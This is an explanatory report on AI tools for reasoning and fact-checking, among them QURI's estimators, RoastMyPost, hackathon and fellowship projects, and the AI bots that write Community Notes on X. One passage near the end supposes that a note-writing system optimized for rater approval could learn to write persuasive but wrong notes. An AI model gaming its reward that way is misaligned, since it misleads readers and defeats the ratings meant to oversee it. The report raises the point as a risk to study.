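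QURI had no measure of the estimates' quality. Gooen warned that they were often highly overconfident, left out important considerations, and could differ greatly between runs. One model's estimate of the social benefits of smoking for a teenager was $500 to $2,000 a year, which he called clearly overconfident. He had also noticed that Claude was sometimes reluctant to say which of several decisions was best, but would readily estimate each one's effect and rank them. That makes the tool more useful, but Claude will also give a precise range when it has little basis for one. It is therefore hard to judge how much time the tool saves, because checking the assumptions may be most of the work.

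### What Gooen expected from language models

Gooen had described his broader hopes in a June 2024 post. He thought language models could automate almost every part of answering an uncertain question, including gathering data, interviewing experts, building models and making forecasts, though not necessarily cheaply or well. He expected AI forecasts to be built into other software, where they might estimate a project's budget or help with unusual insurance claims. He thought people and organizations with better forecasts would make fewer foreseeable mistakes and might fight fewer wars.

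As a safeguard, he also proposed that people who build these tools use them to judge whether further progress would do more harm than good, and stop if it would. This protection is weak because early tools may give wrong answers, and a developer with something to gain can ignore a correct one.

Eight months later, in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, Gooen (2025) was still confident about the technology but expected people to be slow to use it. He argued that bad major decisions often come from conflicts of interest or ideological stubbornness, and that often someone is already recommending the right choice but is ignored. He guessed that improving a company's overall strategy by 20% might raise its profits by only 0.5%. These are good reasons to doubt that better forecasts would prevent as many mistakes as his earlier post implied.

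In 2024 Gooen and Finnveden both argued that AI reasoning is easier to study than human reasoning, because researchers can repeat their experiments. Later evidence supports this but also shows how inconsistent the models are. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) reworded prompts without changing their meaning and found that the performance of even top models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, varied substantially.

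Gooen was less sure about scaffolding, the software developers build around a model to make it useful for a particular job. He thought ambitious tools would need a lot of it, but like Finnveden, he worried that better models could make such work obsolete. He also thought the most likely way for nonprofit projects to fail was by having no impact. In late 2025, scaffolding still helped QURI, which found that letting AI agents plan their own checks of an article cost much more than using a fixed sequence of steps and worked only slightly better. By mid-2026, though, Gooen thought stronger models were weakening the case for a product like Squiggle.

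A commenter on the 2024 post doubted that AI could find creative solutions to political problems. In their example, a foreign government has refused for two decades to sign an agreement with the United States, and forecasters give the agreement a 10% chance of passing within a year. A new ambassador then meets with each member of parliament to ask for public support, and the government signs. The commenter suggested testing whether AI could find such solutions by having forecasters judge a mix of plans from people and AI. Gooen agreed that some human inventions would be hard to match, but thought AI could automate much ordinary strategic work, like that of hedge fund researchers. He also said forecasts can be useful even if the forecaster has no new ideas.

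### RoastMyPost

In December 2025 QURI applied language models to reviewing blog posts and research drafts, with a tool called RoastMyPost. It splits a text into chunks and runs separate checkers on them, several at a time. Most of the checkers use Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their comments appear beside the relevant passages, and the author decides what to change.

| Checker | Method | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
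| Facts | Looks up a claim with the AI search service Perplexity, then judges it | Often lacks context, and checks few claims because searches cost money |
| Fallacies | Looks for reasoning errors from a simple list | Overly critical, and does not search the web |
| Forecasts | Makes its own forecast and flags any that differ greatly from it | Handles only yes-or-no forecasts with a percentage |
| Arithmetic | Recalculates with ordinary math software, or asks a language model if that fails | Handles mainly simple sums |
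| Links | Checks that the linked website exists | Does not check whether the page is relevant |

There is also a spelling checker and a reviewer that reads the whole post and grades it.

Gooen called the rate of false alarms "significant" but did not give a number. He recommended using the tool to find passages that a person should look at again, and warned against treating its results as an authoritative public verdict.

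Several users found that it misread their arguments. It labeled the main thesis of one post false, citing as proof most of the arguments the post was written to rebut. Another user said most of the criticisms were shortsighted. Gooen looked at that user's article and agreed that some checks were wrong. The fact checker had apparently confused the number of animals killed with the number alive at any one time. For another claim, it had run a short search and accepted the official sources, where a smarter system would have searched further. Gooen promised to make the fallacy checker less aggressive and suggested turning it off in the meantime. He said better fact checks would require more searches and so cost more.

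Gooen also pointed out that the fact checker had confirmed most of the claims it examined. The user replied that this didn't help much, because almost none of the flags they had clicked on required an edit. This is expected when errors are rare. Suppose a post makes 50 claims and 2 are false. A checker that catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones would raise, on average, 1.6 correct flags and 4.8 false alarms. Three in four flags would waste the author's time, even though the checker would classify about 90% of the claims correctly.

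Splitting up the text may make this worse. Ought's judges made errors on film reviews when the important context was scattered across the review, and a checker that sees only one chunk of an essay can easily mistake a view the author describes for one the author holds.

Some users liked the tool for catching confusing phrases, and one got useful suggestions for further reading. A writer of philosophical posts had problems with the whole-post reviews but found them somewhat useful for seeing how readers might misunderstand a draft. Even a mistaken comment can help with this, because a human reader might make the same mistake. Another user found the tool helpful for assessing research for the Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research. One user wanted to reply to comments and correct the tool, which might supply missing context better than adding more checkers would.

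### Opinion fuzzing and LongtermWiki

Two days after releasing RoastMyPost, Gooen proposed a way to test how stable an AI's judgment is. *Opinion Fuzzing* recommends asking a question many times with different models, wordings and simulated personas, such as an expert or a skeptic, and studying how the answers vary.

Its hypothetical example is the question of whether US solar capacity will exceed 500 gigawatts by 2030. A single query might return a probability of 65%. Combining twenty wordings, five models and four personas gives 400 queries, and their answers might have a median of 62% and mostly fall between 35% and 85%. The user might also find that asking whether the goal "is achievable" raises the estimate by 12 percentage points. At the prices Gooen listed, 400 short queries cost between $0.11 and $3.80, depending on the model.

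There is decent evidence that averaging helps. Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs competitions for AI systems. The top performer in late 2024 took eight forecasts from two models, dropped the two most extreme and averaged the rest. That season, 76% of prize winners took a mean or median of repeated runs. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) notes that pooled forecasts are typically more accurate than individual ones, for language models as well as people.

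But models learn from similar data, so they tend to make similar mistakes. If each answer has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n answers is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the answers have a correlation of 0.5, ten answers reduce the variance to 55% of the original, and 400 reduce it only to about 50%. An error that all the models share remains however many times the user asks. Gooen acknowledged that the answers could cluster tightly around the wrong value, and that simulated personas might not reflect how real experts disagree.

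The proposal is more convincing as a way to warn users about unreliable forecasts than as a way to correct them. If a small change in wording moves a forecast by 12 points, the user knows not to rely on a single answer. But the user can't tell from the variation alone which wording or persona is biased. Finding that out would require comparing the answers with outcomes.

Gooen's other recent project was LongtermWiki, an encyclopedia written entirely by language models about AI safety, effective altruism and the long-term future. A basic page cost about $3 to $6 and a better one perhaps $10 to $30. Foresight Institute's *Ozzie Gooen*, the page for a 2026 grant to evaluate strategy documents with language models, describes the wiki as his main current project. The wiki contains many percentages and letter grades, and Gooen warned that any without a citation might well be Claude's guess. This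 is a serious flaw in a reference work because readers who repeat such a number may give it more authority than it deserves.

### The end of new work

On June 19, 2026, Gooen announced that QURI would stop developing new software and doing new research. He had felt constrained by how much computing power QURI could afford, and had become more worried that very powerful AI would arrive soon. Google DeepMind had offered him a job in AI safety, and he decided that it had a higher expected value than continuing QURI.

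QURI had always been small. According to the EA Forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute*, by June 2022 it had received more than $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from the FTX Future Fund. Funding later became harder to find, and at one point QURI had raised only about 24% of the lower estimate of its needs for 2025. Its full-time staff had included Sempere and the software engineer Slava Matyuhin, but for the last year the staff was mainly Gooen.

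Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub and RoastMyPost will stay online, with security updates but no major changes. QURI is formally closing Foretold and Metaforecast, two older forecasting projects that had already stopped working. Gooen remains president of the board, and a few part-time contractors will help with upkeep. QURI has enough money for at least four years of basic maintenance.

Gooen said he had not turned Guesstimate or Squiggle into a company because the market was small and he would probably have had to change the product to reach a larger one. He wanted to help researchers in effective altruism and related communities, which he found more motivating than selling to businesses, and he thought a focus on sales would have made this harder. Elicit's move toward drug companies suggests he was right about the trade-off, although Elicit can now pay for staff and computing power from its sales.

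The same person offered to take over QURI and run it more like an incubator. Gooen was hesitant because QURI had little to hand over beyond a simple brand and a small community, and he was unsure that new projects would benefit from being part of it.

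## The hackathon, the fellowship and the competition: getting new tools built

Other groups had already tried different ways to get new epistemic tools built. In 2025 Manifund and Elicit ran a one-day hackathon. That summer FLF paid fellows to develop prototypes, and in 2026 it offered prizes for better ways to investigate disputed questions.

| | Hackathon | Fellowship | Competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
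| Time | 8 hours | 12 weeks | About 6 weeks |
| Money | $10,000, shared by three winners | $25,000–$50,000 for each fellow | About $200,000 in prizes |
| Work wanted | A demo | A plan and a prototype, perhaps leading to a new organization | A reusable method for AI-assisted investigation |

### Nine demos in eight hours

About 40 people came to the hackathon, and the judges saw nine projects. According to Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*, Andreas Stuhlmüller opened the day by arguing that AI would soon change the world so fast that people and organizations would make mistakes simply because they had no time to think. They would use AI to help them decide anyway, he said, so it mattered whether the tools led to wise decisions. He also thought the work had become practical. Models were now cheap enough to check every sentence of a document, and a person with an AI code editor could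 paste in a project description, type "please continue" five times and have a working demo.

Stuhlmüller then asked how anyone could tell whether a tool improves people's thinking or is just fun to play with. The judges could not tell this from watching demos and asking questions, a format that Manifund later admitted favors flashy presentation over usefulness.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Raymond Douglas and Ben Goldhaber had prepared a list of ideas, *Hackathon categories*, in three groups. "Tools for Thought" help people reason. One example was a program that interviews two people who disagree, drafts an account of where and why they differ, and asks each of them for corrections until the account stops changing. "Tools for Awareness" help people make sense of what they read, for instance by adding context to misleading sentences anywhere on the web. "Epistemic Evals" test AI systems. One suggestion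 was to measure imprecision in "microlies", counting a blatant falsehood as one lie and a small departure from the exact truth as a fraction of one.

Campbell Hutcheson won a prize for Symphronesis, which finds comments that dispute part of a post on the forum LessWrong and highlights the disputed passages. Readers can jump from a highlighted passage to the objection. Finnveden, who was there, thought it was unfortunate that the tool was built for LessWrong, which already supported this kind of feature better than any other site.

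Panda Smith and Charlie George won with a program that looks for errors serious enough to justify retracting a scientific paper. It judges only the paper's content. They ran it on 100 papers instead of showing one or two flattering examples, and Smith was surprised by how many problems it found. This could mean that a lot of published research is very bad or that the program raises a lot of false alarms, and experts would have to read the flagged papers to find out which.

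The other winner was David Nachman's Squaretable, which helps people make decisions. A language model suggests the options, the factors that matter, a weight for each factor and a value for each option. Ordinary software then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose someone choosing between two jobs gives pay a weight of 3 and free time a weight of 2. Job A has values of 8 and 4, for a total of 32, and Job B has values of 5 and 9, for a total of 33. If the model had rated Job B's free time at 8, Job A would have won. The table lets the user see how much the result depends on that number, which is still the model's guess. Nachman didn't seem to think the model's answers were very good. Stuhlmüller suggested adding one column at a time so that users could check each one.

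Manifund was happy with the hackathon but had hoped for 15 to 20 projects and more people from outside its own circle. Teams from Elicit took two of the three prizes. Manifund saw no clear path from the demos to real use, which it called a standard problem with hackathons. Ben Rachbach and William Saunders built a program to screen all the funding proposals on Manifund's site. It didn't win a prize, but Stuhlmüller said he needed it. Austin Chen of Manifund liked the idea but was not impressed by the program's scores.

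Manifund discussed what it might change next time, and a reply to one reader mentioned looking forward to "some future version", but neither included a date for a second hackathon.

### Twelve weeks with a stipend

The smallest stipend in the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) fellowship was two and a half times the hackathon's total prize fund. The fellowship ran from July 14 to October 3, 2025, and offered an office in the San Francisco Bay Area and expert advice. In its announcement, *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, FLF called the program something between a research fellowship and a startup incubator, and said this kind of work "could be decisive in averting existential risk".

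FLF reasoned that fast changes in AI may disorient leaders. They may misjudge the situation, or understand it and still fail to coordinate, and either could end in catastrophe. AI tools might help everyone follow what is happening and act together, which could calm a race between rivals, the weak point in Finnveden's argument. But "decisive" is a strong word, because a fellow has to build a prototype, someone has to turn it into a product, the right leaders have to use it, and it has to change what they do. The stipend pays for building the prototype. FLF hoped to help turn prototypes into products by inviting fellows to present to funders and by supporting some projects afterwards.

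Someone speaking for FLF wrote in a reply on Forethought's newsletter that people were developing several of the 2025 projects further, in several cases with FLF's help. FLF was uncertain whether it would run more fellowships.

### A bot that writes Community Notes

Nathan Young's project reached the public fastest. Volunteers on the social network X can add a short correction or piece of context, called a Community Note, to a post they think is misleading. Other volunteers rate the note, and X shows it under the post if the ratings are good enough. In 2025 X began to let AI systems write notes too, although only people can rate them.

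Nathan Young, in *World's First AI Community Note*, described how his bot worked:

1. Users ask for a note on a post, and if enough of them do, X may send the post to the bot.
2. Perplexity searches the web and summarizes what it finds, with citations.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 compares the post with this research and drafts a note if it finds a significant error.
4. The software opens the page that the note links to, and Claude checks that the page supports the note. This catches invented web addresses.
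5. Claude rejects the note if the post was a joke or a figure of speech, if the correction is trivial, or if the note says that something did not happen.

Young added the last rule because the bot tended to deny claims after seeing only a small sample of the evidence. His instructions to the model use the August 2025 rumors that President Trump had died as an example. The model should write only that Trump was seen golfing on August 29, according to Reuters, and not that the rumors are false. That note stays true even if the search missed something, and readers can draw the conclusion themselves.

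One of the bot's notes became the first by an AI to win the raters' approval, and Young reported that a lead engineer at X had credited it. People saw the bot's notes more than 700,000 times in three weeks. Young called his bot mediocre and said he probably couldn't have done the work without separate funding from FLF and Jaan Tallinn.

Approval is a fairly demanding test because X doesn't just count votes. In simplified form, its algorithm models each rating as

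rating ≈ average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

The algorithm estimates all of these from past ratings. If only one political side likes a note, the last term accounts for the praise and the estimate of helpfulness stays low. A note gets a high estimate when people who usually disagree with each other like it.

### X builds its own bot

Other developers soon joined in. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the Washington think tank R Street, covers September 2025 to March 2026, when 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. X showed 18.0% of these notes and 8.9% of notes by people. Many notes never get enough ratings for a verdict, but among those that did, 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones were rated helpful.

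These figures favor the bots, because X sends them posts on which users have already signaled that they want a note, while people can write about any post. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by looking at AI and human notes on the same posts. X showed 18% of the human notes and a smaller share of the AI notes. But raters judged only 1.1% of the AI notes unhelpful, against 4.1% of the human ones. The AI also tended to submit its notes later, which left less time to collect ratings, so its lower success rate doesn't show that its notes were worse.

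Even an unapproved note can do harm. The Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a note, drafted by a bot in October 2025, claiming that a new MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was really from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them, which he later deleted. The bot eventually corrected itself.

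By May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing half of all the notes that X displayed, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Indicator described their owners as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, which probably left out the largest operator, X itself. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reported that X's own bot, which runs several accounts, wrote 52% of the displayed notes in June. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X.

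X's bot has to follow the same rules as outside bots. X sets each bot's daily limit by its hit rate, which is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by all its recent notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Because the limit rises much faster than the hit rate, the rule favors whoever can spend the most on improving a bot.

The company had a lot of money to spend, and its bot drafts up to three notes with each of two Grok models, one of which was trained specifically on Community Notes data. Other models predict which posts are worth a note, reject weak drafts, and delete published notes that are getting poor ratings. Young's bot was a much simpler chain of calls to models that anyone could pay to use.

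Of the 32 accounts that earned the right to publish and used it, 19 were still active when Miller and colleagues wrote. They cite Young as an example of an independent developer but do not identify the active accounts, so it is unclear whether his bot is still running. The idea has done well regardless. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the year after X admitted the first AI writer, and in June, 42% of the posts with a helpful note had no note written by a person.

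### The competition and the epistemic stack

FLF next set up a competition and chose the problems itself, instead of choosing people and letting them find a project. *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* (Sourbut and Jacobson, 2026) announced the competition on June 4, with entries due on July 19. Entrants had to show how AI could help people investigate three questions: where COVID-19 came from, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a black hole that destroys the Earth, and whether eggs are good for you.

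FLF picked the cases because they are hard in different ways. Physicists consider the black hole question settled, so the task is to find out what their confidence depends on. The egg question is so vague that working out what to ask may be more than half the work.

COVID-19 has plenty of evidence and no agreement about what it adds up to. In early 2024, two people debated its origin for 15 hours with $100,000 at stake, and both judges decided that the virus came from animals. Six Bayesian analyses of the same evidence gave answers that spanned 23 orders of magnitude. Differences that large can build up from much smaller ones. In a Bayesian analysis,

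final odds = starting odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ,

where each L says how many times more likely one piece of evidence is if the virus came from a laboratory than if it came from animals. If two analysts differ by a factor of 200 on each of ten pieces of evidence, their final odds differ by 200¹⁰, or about 10²³. A reader who sees only the final odds cannot tell which pieces they disagree about.

FLF wanted entrants to make that kind of disagreement visible as part of an "epistemic stack", its term for layers of shared infrastructure that show where a claim comes from, what supports it and how people have assessed it. *A Full Epistemic Stack*, which FLF staff wrote in a personal capacity, explains the layers. To see how they fit together, suppose a news article says that eating an egg a day raises the risk of heart disease.

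In the first layer, ingestion, software saves the article, records who published it and when, and follows its sources back to the original study. It also records how the researchers got their data, in this example by asking people what they ate and tracking their health for years.

The second layer, structure, shows that the claim rests on a link between eggs and heart disease and on the assumption that people who ate more eggs did not differ in other important ways, such as smoking more. It also connects the claim to the wider debate, including studies that found no link, criticisms of the original study and its authors' replies.

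Assessment comes last. A healthy reader and a reader with diabetes might reasonably give the same studies different weight. The FLF staff therefore want to leave judgments of trust to the reader, or to software the reader chooses, and keep the layers underneath as neutral as possible. They think some earlier tools failed to spread because they were too rigid about assigning probabilities.

An ordinary AI research report helps one person once. With a stack, the next person to ask about eggs could start from the saved structure and add to it. Mistakes would accumulate too. If the software misreads a study when ingesting it, everyone who builds on that entry inherits the error. The proposed remedy is to let other people and their AI systems check, endorse or challenge each entry. One commenter doubted that this would be enough, arguing that a lot of money goes into influencing public opinion,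 that political interests have usually captured projects of this kind, and that Wikipedia takes on the biases of the sources it considers reliable.

FLF staff acknowledged that many overambitious epistemic projects had achieved little, and thought the biggest challenge was plausibly getting people to use the tools. The competition partly addressed this because FLF planned to use good entries itself, so the winners were more likely to have a first user than the hackathon teams were. FLF hoped good entries would inform its strategy and affect how it spends millions of dollars a year. It also estimated a 75% chance that it would offer further paid work to anyone who won the $50,000 top prize.

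FLF told judges to ask whether an entry would help someone reason better about the case, work on other cases, improve with better AI, and let other teams build on it. The first question is also Stuhlmüller's, and judges could only estimate the answer by reading the entries. It is unclear who won or how much of the prize money FLF awarded.

### When building becomes cheap

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) gives a longer-term picture of what such projects could become. It describes five tools:

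- Community Notes for the whole internet.
- A highlighter for misleading rhetoric.
- A tracker that scores public figures on whether their past claims and predictions held up.
- Tests of honesty and bias in AI systems.
- A way to trace any claim to its origins, much like the epistemic stack.

Forethought's cost estimates suggest where to start. It guesses that writing a note on a post would cost 1 to 10 cents, which is trivial if thousands of people read it. The highlighter would cost more. Someone who reads 30 pages an hour, at 20 sentences a page, reads 600 sentences. With five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens per call, checking an hour of reading would use 3 million tokens and cost at least a dollar, possibly hundreds. Few people would pay that for everything they read, but a publisher could run the check once for all its readers.

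Costs like these should fall as AI takes over more of the engineering. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that building a useful tool will therefore stop being the hard part. The harder problems will be getting enough computing power, persuading people to use and trust the right tools, and finding out whether a tool is accurate when nobody can easily check its answers. Forethought mainly worries that powerful tools will mislead people in ways they don't notice, and that a mediocre or biased tool will win people's trust early and be hard to replace.

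The hackathon fits the first part of this argument. People built nine projects in a day but lacked a path to users. Young had one, because X already had the readers, the raters and a place to show the notes. His bot could reach hundreds of thousands of people while it was still mediocre. This is a good reason for funders to prefer projects that work within something people already use. The risk is that the platform's owner can build its own version, as X did. Finnveden had warned that richer companies might do this.

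Not all of the cheaply built bots were good. Two of the 24 AI accounts in R Street's study did clearly worse than the average human writer, with success rates of 31.6% and 46.2% among notes that got a verdict. Ratings on X revealed this quickly, but few other epistemic tools get such fast feedback.

But the ratings measure whether people with different views find a note helpful, not whether it is true. For notes written by people, helpfulness and accuracy seem to go together. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. X now trains a model on what raters liked and uses other models to predict what they will like next. A system optimized for approval could learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. The ratings alone would not reveal this, so someone would have to check a sample of recent AI notes against the evidence.

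Human attention is also becoming scarce, which Forethought partly anticipated when it said that relying on human judgment would become relatively more expensive. More than half of the notes still waiting for a verdict in June had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for a note to appear, so adding more bots would not help much unless people had time to rate their notes. Much of the engineering in X's bot is meant to avoid wasting raters' time.

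Forethought suggests that groups with good motives and little money could evaluate tools publicly instead of building them. X makes this unusually easy by publishing its notes, ratings and scoring algorithm. Evaluators still need to be careful, because studies of X's notes by R Street and by Li and Bakker reached opposite conclusions about whether X is more likely to display a note written by a person or by an AI.
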